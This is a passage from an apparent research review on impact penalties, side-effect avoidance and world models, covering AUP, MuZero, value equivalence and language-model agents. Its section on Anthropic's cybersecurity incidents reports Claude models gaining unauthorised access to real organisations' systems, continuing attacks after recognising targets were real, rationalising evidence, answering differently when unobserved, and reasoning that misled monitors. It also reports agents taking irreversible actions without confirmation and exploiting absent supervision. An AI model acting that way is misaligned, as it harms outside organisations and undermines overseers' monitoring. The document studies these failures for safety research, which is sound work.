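*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) extends part of the approach behind the SafeLife result, which was published earlier that year. It trains a separate safety agent on the impact penalty that SafeLife can supply at each step, aiming to reuse that agent across different tasks. The evaluation used boards that the agents had not trained on, which is a stricter test than reusing the training boards. But the simulator calculates the penalty from a complete record of the cells, so the method doesn't test what a learned summary would miss. A robot outside a simulation would need another source for the penalty.

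A code repository called *Auxiliary Utility Preservation* applies AUP to Procgen, a collection of video games with randomly generated levels. Turner wrote in his blog post that the method had needed less engineering than he expected, but that he remained "somewhat pessimistic" about using impact penalties to control artificial general intelligence.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) later formalized the aim behind these penalties. An AI begins without knowing its true objective, which a person reveals later. Until then, it tries to stay able to do well on a range of plausible objectives. This gives the AI a reason to leave a distant village alone if one of those objectives concerns the village and the AI can predict how its actions will affect it. The dissertation repeats the 2020 warning about distant effects.

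Overman and Bayati applied their overseer-based version of AUP to language-model agents. In a text-based adventure game, it reduced the rate of avoidable ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. Penalties of any kind are less common for language-model agents. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly examined these agents' side effects in evaluation rather than in training.

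Partial observability has received a theoretical answer. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adapts AUP to an agent that cannot observe the true state of the world and has only beliefs about it. Low impact is the fourth of the agent's five priorities and ranks above its task. For $k$ auxiliary goals $u_i$, each scored from 0 to 1, the penalty for a single step is

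$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl|\,\bar u_i(b)-\bar u_i(b')\,\bigr|$$

where $b$ is the agent's belief before acting, $b'$ is its belief about the situation afterwards, and $\bar u_i$ is the expected value of goal $i$ under the belief in brackets. The agent doesn't need to see a thing to protect it. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that a hut stands behind a hill, and that a landslide it is about to cause would destroy any hut there. If one of ten goals gives 1 for a standing hut and 0 otherwise, the expected value of that goal falls from 0.3 to 0, which adds 0.03 to the penalty. If the agent has never considered that there might be a hut, the expected value is 0 both before and after the landslide, and the penalty does not change.

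## Planning models trained only to predict reward and value

Nayebi's agent can protect a hut that it has never seen, but only if its model includes the possibility of huts. When an agent learns its model from experience, the possibilities the model includes depend largely on what it is trained to predict. MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, is a clear example because it is trained to predict only what helps it choose moves. MuZero has no impact penalty, so any claim about what such a penalty would miss is inferred from how the model learns.

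### How MuZero learns

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program designed to plan without being given the rules of its game. Its model has three parts. The representation function turns recent observations, such as the last few screens of an Atari game, into a block of numbers called the hidden state. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function takes a hidden state and estimates the policy (how promising each action is) and the value (the total reward still to come). MuZero plans by simulating sequences of actions through these hidden states.

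Training replays recorded games. The model starts from one recorded moment, follows the next five actions that the program really took, and makes its predictions at each step. The training loss adds up the errors:

$$l=\sum_{k=0}^{5}\Bigl[\,l^r(u_k,r_k)+l^v(z_k,v_k)+l^p(\pi_k,p_k)\Bigr]+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $r_k$, $v_k$ and $p_k$ are the reward, value and policy predicted for step $k$. The program compares them, respectively, with the reward it received ($u_k$), an estimate of later reward based on how the game continued ($z_k$), and the preferences that a full search produced at that moment ($\pi_k$). The last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small.

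No term in MuZero's training loss compares the model's output with the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that the hidden state need not contain enough information to reconstruct the observation, and need not match the true state of the environment. They present this as an advantage because the model has to represent much less, and the results support them. In Go, chess and shogi, MuZero matched the superhuman play of AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% on a scale where human testers score 100%, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier program.

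Suppose the delivery agent learns its model in the same way, from camera pictures, and its reward counts only parcels. The camp beside the road is visible in the pictures, but the rewards, values and best actions are the same whether the tents are standing or flattened, so the loss doesn't depend on whether the hidden state distinguishes the two cases. If training happens to give both the same hidden state, any auxiliary goal computed from that state will have the same value in both, and the penalty for flattening the tents will be zero.

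### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what this kind of training requires of a model. They start from the Bellman update, a standard calculation in reinforcement learning. It takes a policy $\pi$, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and a function $v$ that gives every state a score:

$$\mathcal T_\pi v(s)=\mathbb E\bigl[\,r(s,A)+\gamma\,v(S')\,\bigr]$$

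This is the expected reward for the next action $A$ plus the discounted score of the state $S'$ that follows. Value equivalence is always relative to some chosen policies, collected in a set $\Pi$, and some chosen functions, collected in a set $\mathcal V$. Two models are value equivalent if, whichever policy from $\Pi$ and function from $\mathcal V$ one picks, both models give the same update in every state. A model that is value equivalent to the real environment computes these updates correctly but may be wrong about everything else.

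In the two-route example, route B earns 9 and leads to a state where the parcel has arrived and the camp is in ruins. Suppose a learned model predicts that the parcel arrives and the camp is still standing. If $\mathcal V$ contains only the value of future deliveries, both end states might score 0, and the true and learned models would both give an update of 9. If $\mathcal V$ also contains a function that scores a standing camp as 1 and a ruined one as 0, then with a discount factor of 0.9, the true update under that function is 9 and the learned model's is 9.9, so the learned model is no longer acceptable.

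Engineers have a good reason to want the freedom that value equivalence gives, because a model that can represent only a few distinctions works best when those distinctions matter to the task. Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent training with ordinary training on observed transitions in small simulations of navigation, catching and pole-balancing. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when the researchers restricted the models' complexity.

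### How quickly extra functions pin a model down

Adding policies to $\Pi$ or functions to $\mathcal V$ can only shrink the set of acceptable models. When $\Pi$ contains every policy and $\mathcal V$ every function, only the true model is acceptable, so the set is empty if the class of models under consideration does not contain the true model.

For a finite environment with known rewards, Grimm and colleagues also bound the number of free dimensions left, meaning the number of independent ways in which an acceptable model can still vary. With $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions, $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions, it is at most

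$$|S|\,\bigl(|S||A|-mk\bigr)$$

With 10 states and 2 actions, a model has 20 lists of probabilities, one for each state-action pair. Each list has 10 entries that must sum to 1, so 9 can vary freely, and an unconstrained model has 180 free dimensions.

| Independent policies | Independent functions | Free dimensions left, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180 |
| 2 | 3 | 140 |
| 2 | 6 | 80 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 |
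| 1 | 10 | 100 |

The bound is a little loose because it ignores the rule that probabilities sum to 1. With that rule included, 3 functions leave at most 120 dimensions undetermined, unless some combination of them gives every state the same score. The effects of policies and functions multiply, because a function gives information about an action's consequences only if some policy takes that action. With a single policy, even 10 functions leave up to 100 dimensions undetermined.

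The functions must also be independent, because a function that is a weighted sum of others already in the set adds nothing.

A single function constrains a model so little because the model can give the correct expected score while predicting the wrong outcomes. Suppose a function gives 1 to an intact camp, 0.5 to a damaged one and 0 to a ruined one. A model that predicts certain damage and a model that predicts an equal chance of an intact or a ruined camp both give an expected score of 0.5. Their expected scores would differ under a second function that changed only the damaged camp's score.

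Grimm and colleagues assume that the agent already has a well-defined set of states, and they leave open how this kind of training would shape a state representation that the agent has to build for itself. The learned model is therefore "true" only of the states the agent already has. Ten independent functions determine exactly how the agent moves among its ten states, but if those states don't distinguish a standing camp from a ruined one, the model can't represent the camp's destruction.

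Checking the model on more policies while keeping the same reward does not necessarily help either. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, restrict the functions to real value functions, which measure how much task reward a policy would earn. They argue that minimising MuZero's loss also limits the model's error by this standard. Under this restriction, several different models can remain acceptable however many policies are checked. In particular, if part of the state never affects what any of the policies earns, the model may give that part arbitrary dynamics.

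An impact penalty could therefore go wrong even if the hidden state retains some information about the camp. If the model's dynamics are arbitrary, it might predict that the camp collapses whenever the agent turns left, and a penalty based on that prediction would punish left turns.

### Putting auxiliary goals into the training

MuZero's model predicts value for one task, so it cannot supply the $Q_i$ that AUP needs for its auxiliary goals. A designer could add a reward output and a value output for each auxiliary goal and include their errors in the loss. The result of Grimm and colleagues implies that each independent goal can narrow the set of acceptable models. Training on a goal whose value depends on the camp would push the representation function to retain information about the tents.

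The full collapse to one model is not achievable in practice. A world with only 30 yes-or-no features has more than a billion states, and the bound reaches zero only with as many independent functions as states. But computing a penalty correctly requires only correct values for the goals in its formula, so successfully training the model on exactly those goals would be enough. The penalty would then cover only what those goals distinguish. If no goal's value changes when the camp falls, the penalty stays the same even if the model predicts the camp's fate perfectly.

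Random goals look more promising than the bound suggests, because a random score over all the states almost certainly gives a standing camp and a ruined one different numbers. If every action has one certain outcome and the model also predicts single outcomes, one function that scores every state differently is enough, in principle, to determine the model completely. Such a function is hard to learn, however. Among a billion states with scores between 0 and 1, neighbouring scores differ by about a billionth, and a network whose predictions are off by 1% cannot tell them apart. A milder version of this problem appeared in SafeLife, where goals based on longer summaries were harder to learn.

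### A goal can use only the distinctions in its data

The designer still has to choose what to define the auxiliary goals on. A goal defined on the hidden state of an already trained MuZero cannot distinguish two situations that the hidden state has merged, and training the model on that goal would not separate them either. A goal defined on the camera image can train the model to represent anything the image shows, but not something out of view, such as a camp behind a hill.

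*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests this limit with a robot arm holding a pan of wax on a hotplate. The wax had to stay at or below 72°C, and a safety filter was supposed to lift the pan whenever its world model predicted overheating. The researchers trained one model on colour images and another on both colour and infrared images. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with the model trained on both, but left it on the hotplate in 85% of trials with the colour-only model.

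They also measured how much each kind of picture reduced uncertainty about whether the wax was overheating, on a scale from 0 to 1. Infrared scored 0.801 and colour 0.221. Overall accuracy would have hidden this gap because most moments in the data were safe. A classifier using the colour pictures was right 87% of the time, but when safe and unsafe moments counted equally, its accuracy fell to 62.6%, not far above guessing.

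In a third version, the model still received only colour pictures but had to predict the infrared ones during training. The filter now lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With the new training target, the model had apparently learned that lifting the pan keeps the wax from overheating, although Kim and colleagues could not isolate which part of the model had improved. It had not learned to detect heat from the colour pictures, which still removed only 0.15 of the uncertainty. The filter also acted earlier than in the infrared version, and at more variable temperatures.

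A richer training target can therefore improve a model, but here the extra distinction came from an infrared camera, which the researchers had chosen because they knew heat mattered. A goal defined only on the colour pictures could not have supplied information missing from them. Kim and colleagues describe such gaps as "unknown unknowns", in contrast to a hand-written state variable that the robot cannot measure but can at least be uncertain about.

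A second task in the same paper shows that caution can make up for missing information, but at the expense of avoiding harmless actions too. The robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill once it had happened, but not whether the bottle was full. The camera-only model rated a spill unlikely for more than half of the movements that caused one. After the researchers reset the model's alarm threshold using 50 recorded spills, the robot spilled rice in only 14% of trials with a full bottle, the same as with a model that had a touch sensor. But it poured from an empty bottle only 18% of the time, compared with 60% with the touch-sensor model.

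Sometimes the agent's data contains the missing information, but the training target leaves it out. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) examines models that learn to predict a summary of the next video frame. A single frame shows where an object is but not how fast it is moving, so these targets do not require the model to keep information about velocity. Extending the summary to record the difference between frames fixed the problem without any new sensor.

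### Models that redraw what they observe

An alternative to MuZero's approach is to train the model to reconstruct its observations. The best-known examples are the Dreamer models, which, as *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) explains, learn to predict rewards and to reconstruct the image, pixel by pixel, from the latent state. *TaskSense* (2026) notes that this encourages the latent state to keep information from the whole image, whether or not it matters for control. This is an improvement for an impact penalty, because the camp is in the image and leaving it out of the latent state now increases the reconstruction error.

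A model scored on pixel error may be penalized only slightly for leaving out a camp. If the camp covers 2 by 2 pixels of a 64 by 64 picture, it accounts for 0.1% of the pixels, and a model that replaces it with grass will have an almost perfect score. The penalty for omitting something is in proportion to the area it covers and how sharply it stands out, so the model is more likely to represent a hillside than a beaver.

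*Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in the video game Hollow Knight. A model called STORM reconstructed the large background areas accurately but missed the player's character and the boss it was fighting, the two most important things on the screen for the task. Training would have put even less pressure on the model to represent an object that had no bearing on the task.

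To fix this, they built the model partly from objects. A person marks the important objects in about 6 to 12 frames, and an existing vision network then tracks them and gives the world model a separate description of each. On 26 Atari games, the average score rose from 114.2% to 134.8% of the human level. In the games where the vision network could find every relevant object, the average rose from 147.7% to 186.2%, but in the others it rose only from 80.8% to 83.4%.

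The researchers marked two to four objects per game, choosing ones that mattered for playing. A designer who used this method for an impact penalty would have to mark the camp, and so would again need a long list of things to protect. Zhang and colleagues also kept a small version of the whole picture, so the model could still represent an unmarked camp, but only through the kind of pixel-based training that had failed to capture the boss. Their method also has trouble with identical objects, such as a row of matching tents, and with walls and open spaces.

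An object-based model can also improve on one that isn't trained to reconstruct the scene. *Underwater C3-JEPA* (2026) compares two models for controlling an underwater salvage robot. One learned only to predict its own next latent state, and joint angles estimated from that state were off by 9.81° on average. An object-based model trained partly to reconstruct the scene roughly halved the error.

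### What survives in the latent state

Researchers usually test for a missing feature by training a probe, a simple model trained to predict the feature from the latent state. They can also train a decoder to redraw the scene from the latent state. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) did this with MuZero on five games.

In the board games Go and Gomoku, the decoder recovered the stones well. In the Atari game Breakout, it could not reconstruct the ball, and in Ms. Pacman it reconstructed none of the moving objects clearly. The Breakout agent still scored 359 on average, close to the 383 of an agent without a decoder, and the Ms. Pacman agent scored 4,529, compared with 3,733 without a decoder.

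The hidden state may still have contained the ball's position even though the decoded pictures did not show it. An agent can hardly play Breakout well without some information about where the ball is, and the decoder, like any model trained on pixel errors, had little incentive to draw small objects. The experiment is better evidence of a limit on how far ahead the model can predict. MuZero is trained to predict only five steps ahead, and for the Atari games the decoded pictures followed the real game over five steps but not over long runs. An impact penalty on slow damage would depend on those longer predictions.

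*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that adding a term for reconstructing observations to MuZero's loss made its model more accurate but did not fundamentally change the role of planning.

*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) reports a more controlled test, using a feature that the agent needs in order to act well but does not control. A model trained only to predict its own future latent states lost the feature almost entirely. A probe detected the feature with an accuracy of 0.510, close to chance, when the latent state had 16 numbers, and 0.558 when it had 1,024. When the researchers also trained the model to predict reward, accuracy was 1.00 at every size from 16 to 512.

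Enlarging the latent state therefore did almost nothing, while adding one relevant prediction target solved the problem. This agrees with the theory of Grimm and colleagues, in which the functions determine what an acceptable model must keep. But reward prediction preserved the feature because the reward depended on it, so the same training would not have helped the model represent the camp.

A model can also represent an object and then lose it while predicting ahead. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) tests V-JEPA 2, a family of video models from Meta, on scenes in which a box closes over an object. A probe could read the object almost perfectly from the model's representation of the observed video, but after the box had closed, it found the object in the model's predictions in only 2% of scenes. Cruise's software similarly lost the woman under the car. For objects carried inside a moving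 container, 3,000 further training steps fixed this. The extra training used the same kind of computer-generated scenes as the test, so the fix might not extend to real video.

Some models keep more information than their training requires. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), a model was trained only to predict its own next latent state, but a decoder could reconstruct the scene more accurately as training went on. The weaker model in the underwater experiment had the same design. That design kept the contents of simple simulated scenes but lost much of what a salvage robot needs, so a designer cannot infer from the training method alone that the model will represent a camp.

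Some of this research counts it as progress when a model stops representing irrelevant objects. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) probes for both objects that matter to a robot's task and distractors that do not, and a model scores better if the distractors are harder to find. *TaskSense* likewise introduces task relevance before the model encodes the image. The aim is to make agents less easily confused by moving backgrounds. But an animal that wanders through the scene is a distractor by this definition, and a model with a perfect score would give an impact penalty no information about the animal.

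### Sufficient for the task and sufficient for safety

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish task sufficiency from safety sufficiency in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey that draws on 163 works. A latent state can contain everything needed to predict reward and still be insufficient for safety, because two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the agent needs to know to choose a safe action. The survey sorts world models into five overlapping families, each with a typical gap.

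| Family | Example | What may be missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compact latent states | Dreamer | hazards compressed away or merged with other states |
| Value-equivalent models | MuZero | facts that matter for safety but not for the task |
| Models that generate pictures or video | Genie, which generates environments that a user can act in | correct causes and physics, behind a realistic image |
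| Models of objects and space | OccWorld, which predicts which parts of a street will be occupied | rare or hidden objects, and alternative futures |
| Models combined with the part that acts or evaluates | a network that predicts both the future and the next action | an independent check, because shared parts share their errors |

Wang and colleagues also propose a test of whether an error in a model matters. A researcher gives two models the same situation and candidate plans, then compares their conclusions about safety, such as which plans are permissible and which is safest. If any conclusion differs, the error is critical to the decision. If the delivery agent's model were compared with a reference model that includes the camp, the test would detect the error, because the reference model would rank route A as safer. If the reference model also lacked the camp, the conclusions would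 match and the test would miss the error.

The survey also recommends probing the latent state for hazards. To test whether the state represents the camp, a researcher needs pictures labelled by whether the camp is standing, so someone must already have thought of the camp.

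## Language-model agents: does broad knowledge fill the gap?

A designer who uses a language model has less need to think of the camp in advance, because the model learns from huge collections of text that mention camps, beavers and groundwater whether or not any task requires them. Klassen and colleagues hoped that learned planning models might offer a similarly large vocabulary. An agent built on a language model can therefore describe many harms that its designer never listed, but an impact penalty needs more than a description.

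### Concept, recognition and prediction

Suppose an agent has to free up space on a company's server by deleting a folder of old files, and a clinic's appointment system still reads one of those files every night. To register the harm, the agent needs the concept of a clinic that depends on its records. It also has to recognise that such a clinic depends on this particular folder, and to predict that deleting the folder will break the appointment system. For a single possible harm, a simple penalty would be

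$$\text{Penalty}=w\,p\,q$$

where $w$ is the weight of the harm, $p$ is the probability that the vulnerable thing is present, and $q$ is how much the action raises the chance of damaging it if it is. An agent without the concept never includes the harm in the calculation, which has the same effect as setting $w$ to zero. The penalty is zero if any of the three factors is zero. Cruise's software had a category for people, for example, but did not register the woman under the car.

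Broad knowledge mostly gives an agent the relevant concepts. It can also help the agent recognize when they apply, because an agent that opens a file and finds patients' names can infer what they probably mean. It also helps the agent predict consequences that follow a common pattern.

### The case for broad knowledge

An agent that uses language can also ask about what it doesn't know. Suppose the agent gains 10 points for deleting the folder and loses 100 if the appointment system breaks. If the folder is still in use, deleting it has a 90% chance of breaking the system. Asking the server's owner takes time, which loses the agent 1 point. The owner always answers correctly, and the agent leaves the folder alone if the clinic needs it.

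| Agent's estimate that the folder is in use | Delete at once | Ask first | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 1% | 9.1 | 8.9 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 50% | −35 | 4 | 0 |

With these numbers, asking is the best choice for any estimate between 1.25% and 90%, so a vague suspicion is enough to protect the clinic. But below 1.25% the agent deletes the folder without asking, and it will do this if the dependency has not occurred to it.

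Learned simulators might improve agents' forecasts. Yang (2026) argues in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* that agents should do most of their learning inside a world model trained on records of real interactions. This model would predict what each action does and how well the result serves the task. Engineers could also use it to test agents before release. Yang considers computer use a suitable domain because an agent learning on a live account could move money or do something irreversible.

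If the records include cases in which a deleted file broke another organisation's software, such a model might predict the clinic's problem. Yang also wants it to predict the cost of each action, but gives time and computing resources as examples. A designer would have to add harm to outsiders.

Realistic simulators may also make it harder for an agent to tell whether its actions have real victims, because simulated and real computers look more alike. This became important in 2026, when several agents in security tests reached real systems.

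### What Anthropic's models took their surroundings to be

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompts told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. The prompts also set no limits on which systems the models could search.

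Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to the models' false belief that real systems were part of the exercise. On that account, the models had the right concepts but did not recognise that real organisations were present. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said. The Next Web's article on the reassessment, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, still gave the simpler account, describing a model that believed false information from its environment.

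For the reassessment, researchers read the models' written reasoning, asked them follow-up questions and examined their internal activity. They also restarted runs from intermediate points with edited evidence to see whether the models would act differently. By then, the company had found a fourth incident, from January.

| Model | What it took its surroundings to be | Was this a gap in representation? |
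|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | a real company that it assumed was part of the exercise | no, it recognised that the target was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | a simulation, according to its repeated statements | not established |
| Internal research model | a replica of the whole internet, until it concluded that the target was real | possibly a failure of recognition, with signs of biased reasoning |
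| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | not yet analysed in depth | unknown |

Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs. In every run it eventually recognised that the company was real, but this never made it stop. It assumed that the company was a permitted target and rarely questioned this. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. A penalty on damage to real systems would have applied to this harm, unless the designer had exempted damage that the agent believed was authorised.

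Mythos 5 is the most informative case. Early in its run, it reasoned that if it were on the real internet, a step it was considering would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, and later interpreted outside systems' responses as a scripted part of the test. When it took the step, it did not know about the organisation it would harm. But its general prediction of a real-world attack covered victims it could not name, so it had both the concept and the prediction.

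The September tests make it doubtful that Mythos 5 lacked recognition either. When researchers edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not change meaningfully unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. In its original reasoning, it had several times responded to signs of the real internet by noting that its next step would work whether or not the environment was simulated. The analysis of its internal activity weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. This evidence does not establish that Mythos 5 failed to represent the harm, so the incident should not count as a gap in representation.

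The internal research model's case is closer to a failure of recognition. The model spent considerable time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a copy. Most of the evidence it had gathered suggested that it was real, and Anthropic found weak signs that the model had rationalised this evidence away to continue its task. It stopped when it recognised that the target was real. But when researchers restarted the run from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

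Anthropic later built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the test cannot show whether they would recognise a real target. All the evidence so far comes from Anthropic, which has agreed to give METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, access to transcripts and staff for its own investigation.

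### Whose estimate should the penalty use?

The incidents are relevant to a penalty that takes its values of $p$ and $q$ from a language model. Before each action, a program could prompt the model to predict what would change, who would be affected and how likely each effect was, then do the same for inaction. Overman and Bayati's version of AUP is similar in that other models can supply its scores.

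If the program had accepted Mythos 5's statement that everything was simulated, $p$ and the penalty would both have been zero. With a 10% probability that the systems were real, the penalty would have been a tenth of the full amount, which can still exceed the task's reward if the harm is large. The program should therefore ask the model for a probability rather than a yes-or-no answer, although a model with a reason to continue might understate the probability too.

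Asking the agent itself is risky. When asked follow-up questions, Mythos 5 sometimes admitted that its actions might have had real consequences, but its answers were inconsistent, and it was more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Training on the penalty could make this worse by adding an incentive to make plans appear harmless, which Naiff and Goel described.

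A separate copy of the model might be better at judging whether a system is real. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs from the run, without the earlier history, the copies were much more likely than the original to read them as signs of a real system. The model could apparently recognize those signs, but the history made this harder. A fresh copy also lacks legitimate context, though. Security exercises often include realistic details, so a copy that judged by appearances alone might raise false alarms in a properly isolated test.

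If the copy read the agent's reasoning, it would have the context but could also repeat the agent's mistake. Anthropic tested monitors that review a model's written reasoning after a run. They caught all the incidents except the one involving Mythos 5, which they would have missed because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The company's new live monitors, which can block actions, caught the behaviour reliably.

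### Context that the agent does not have

Sceptics of broad knowledge can point to cases where a model has general knowledge of a danger but lacks a local fact. For example, its training text does not include which clinic uses which folder on a private server, and a larger model may have more information about clinics but still lack this fact. In the office example from Gao and colleagues, the agent's general knowledge could cover priorities, equipment and company policy, but not the hidden rule that connected them.

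Tool descriptions could supply some of this information. *Small agents should know what their tools do* presents EffectWorld, a simulated office in which every tool has a declared effect and a list of the resources it reads and changes. A tool may compute something, read data, make a change that someone can correct later, or do something irreversible. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipients will have read it, even though the only change in the mailbox is one extra message.

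These declarations let a program check an agent's actions. An agent fails a task if it changes anything outside the goal, repeats an action such as a payment, changes something without first reading its current state, or takes an irreversible action without the user's confirmation. The researchers trained several small open models on correct examples from the office, then tested the models on familiar tasks, on harder office tasks and in an online shop whose tools had not appeared in training. The table gives the results for a model with 4 billion parameters.

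| Measure | Before training | After training | After training with effects in the tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 498 familiar office tasks | 52.6% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Success on 775 harder office tasks | 51.7% | 81.5% | 81.2% |
| Success on 547 shopping tasks | 74.4% | 82.6% | 83.9% |
| Irreversible actions without confirmation in the shop | 7 | 24 | 19 |
| Success when two contacts shared a first name | 0% | 0% | 0% |

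Training made the model better at its work everywhere, but less likely to ask before paying, cancelling or refunding in the shop. The untrained model had usually asked, so it already had the concept of an irreversible payment. The researchers conclude that training had made the habit of confirming depend on the names of the office tools. In the third version, they added the declared effects to the tool descriptions and renamed the tools in a third of the office examples. The share of purchases made after confirmation rose from 32% to 50%, but the number of effect-safety violations per task did not fall significantly.

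Two smaller models and another of similar size showed the same pattern. Before training, they each took one or two unconfirmed irreversible actions in the shop, and afterwards they took 45, 6 and 39. Training the 4-billion-parameter model to decline requests that its tools could not serve restored its ability to decline, but unexpectedly raised its unconfirmed actions in the shop to 64.

The contacts task tests recognition directly. The user gave a first name that two people shared, and the agent had to ask which one the user meant. No version of the agent succeeded. An early trained version invited the wrong person to a meeting in 22 of 45 tasks and replied to people who had never written in 29 of 47. The untrained model, which was more hesitant, did better on the reply tasks. Being able to ask did not help, because the models had not learned when to ask. The researchers suggest that the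 models need examples of this kind of question.

These models are small and far weaker than the leading systems of 2026, so their failure rates do not carry over to those systems. The study also measures what agents do, which is only indirect evidence of what they predict. An agent might know that a payment is final and make it anyway. The simulated user confirmed any proposal it recognised, even one to act on the wrong person or item, so an agent could ask for confirmation and still cause harm.

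More capable agents make related mistakes. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do*, a 2026 study by Jiapeng Li found that leading agents repeated a change in 56–74% of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. In one comparison, giving each request a unique key that let the system recognise repeats cut the rate from 28% to 4%. In ClawsBench, another 2026 test, agents handling simulated mail, calendars and documents took unsafe actions in 7–33% of runs.

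Researchers can test prediction more directly by asking a model, before a tool runs, what will change, and then comparing its answer with what happens. The failed predictions on World of Workflows are mainly evidence of missing information, since a model that fails without being told a hidden rule might succeed once the rule is in its instructions.

Developers can also use a language model to rehearse actions. EffectWorld describes ToolEmu, a 2024 system in which a language model imitates the tools, so that developers can find risky actions without real consequences. The imitation could show that deleting shared files often breaks other software. It could include an invented clinic as a plausible example, but it could not show whether this server has one.

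### Learning dangers from one bit

If an agent lacks a local fact, a warning after it does damage may help it work out what it missed. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) tested this on five small grid games and five written scenarios. Each had a visible reward and a hidden score that also counted safety. The agent wrote a plan, a simulator carried it out, and the agent then received a yes-or-no signal of whether each step had been dangerous, with no explanation or measure of severity. This signal served as an outcome label, a record from outside the agent's model of whether harm had occurred. Such labels can also train robots.

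After three attempts in a grid game, or five in a written scenario, the language model searched the warnings for patterns and rewrote a short list of rules in its own prompt. The model itself did not change. The experiment had three such rounds, and Gallego ran it with three random seeds on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

In one game, pushing a box straight down was quicker but trapped it in a corner. This earned a visible reward of 45 and a hidden score of 35, while a detour earned 43 on both. With warnings, the median hidden score in the last round was 43 for both models. When the models reflected on reward alone, without warnings, it was 35. One of Claude's rules was that approaching the box from the north was dangerous but approaching from the west was safe, although the warnings had not included the direction or the reason.

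A written scenario about moving a database gives the sceptics some support. The agent could change the database's structure step by step or replace it in one go. The description presented replacement only as the faster option, but replacement lost 10 points in a hidden score for irreversible data loss. Both models triggered a warning in every attempt of the last round when warnings were hidden from them, but neither triggered any when warnings were shown. Both could presumably have explained the danger of overwriting a database if asked, but they did not act on it unprompted. Their choice is not clear evidence of a bad prediction, though, because the description did not say that replacing the structure would destroy data.

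Reflection without warnings could make behaviour worse. In a boat-racing game, Claude took the safe direction and got a hidden score of 20 when its prompt stayed the same. When it revised its rules using reward alone, its median hidden score in the last round fell to −10.

The agents also needed broad knowledge to use the warnings. Gallego found that when the prompt said little about how a game worked, agents could not think of another route and the warnings became uninformative. With a full description of the mechanics, the models usually found safe behaviour within one or two rounds. In three games that allowed a comparison, a single warning for the whole attempt eventually worked as well as a warning for each step.

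The signal also remained useful despite many false alarms. When half of all safe steps triggered a false warning, Claude's hidden score fell by an average of 15% across the five games, ranging from no loss in two games to 59% in another. The models could filter out warnings that did not recur in the same situation.

Missed warnings are probably more harmful, as Gallego suspects, but the experiments did not test them. If a monitor caught a danger only one time in ten, an agent that met that danger once in each of nine attempts would have a 39% chance of never being warned.

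One of the games shows that an agent can act unsafely without receiving a warning. Crossing a certain tile always took 30 points off the hidden score, but it reduced the visible reward only when a supervisor was present. The warning went off when a step's hidden reward was lower than its visible reward, so an agent that crossed the tile under supervision received no warning. Claude's median number of warnings in the last round was zero, but its median hidden score was 25, compared with 41 for the safe route. An agent would average 25 if it took the safe route once and crossed the tile under supervision twice.

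The models wrote rules only for dangers they had already encountered. The simulator computed each warning from the hidden score, but in a real deployment a human reviewer or an automatic monitor would have to provide the warning. The agent on the company's server would get no warning if the clinic never found out why its appointments had disappeared.

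## Signals from outside the model: splashed pedestrians and a colliding robot

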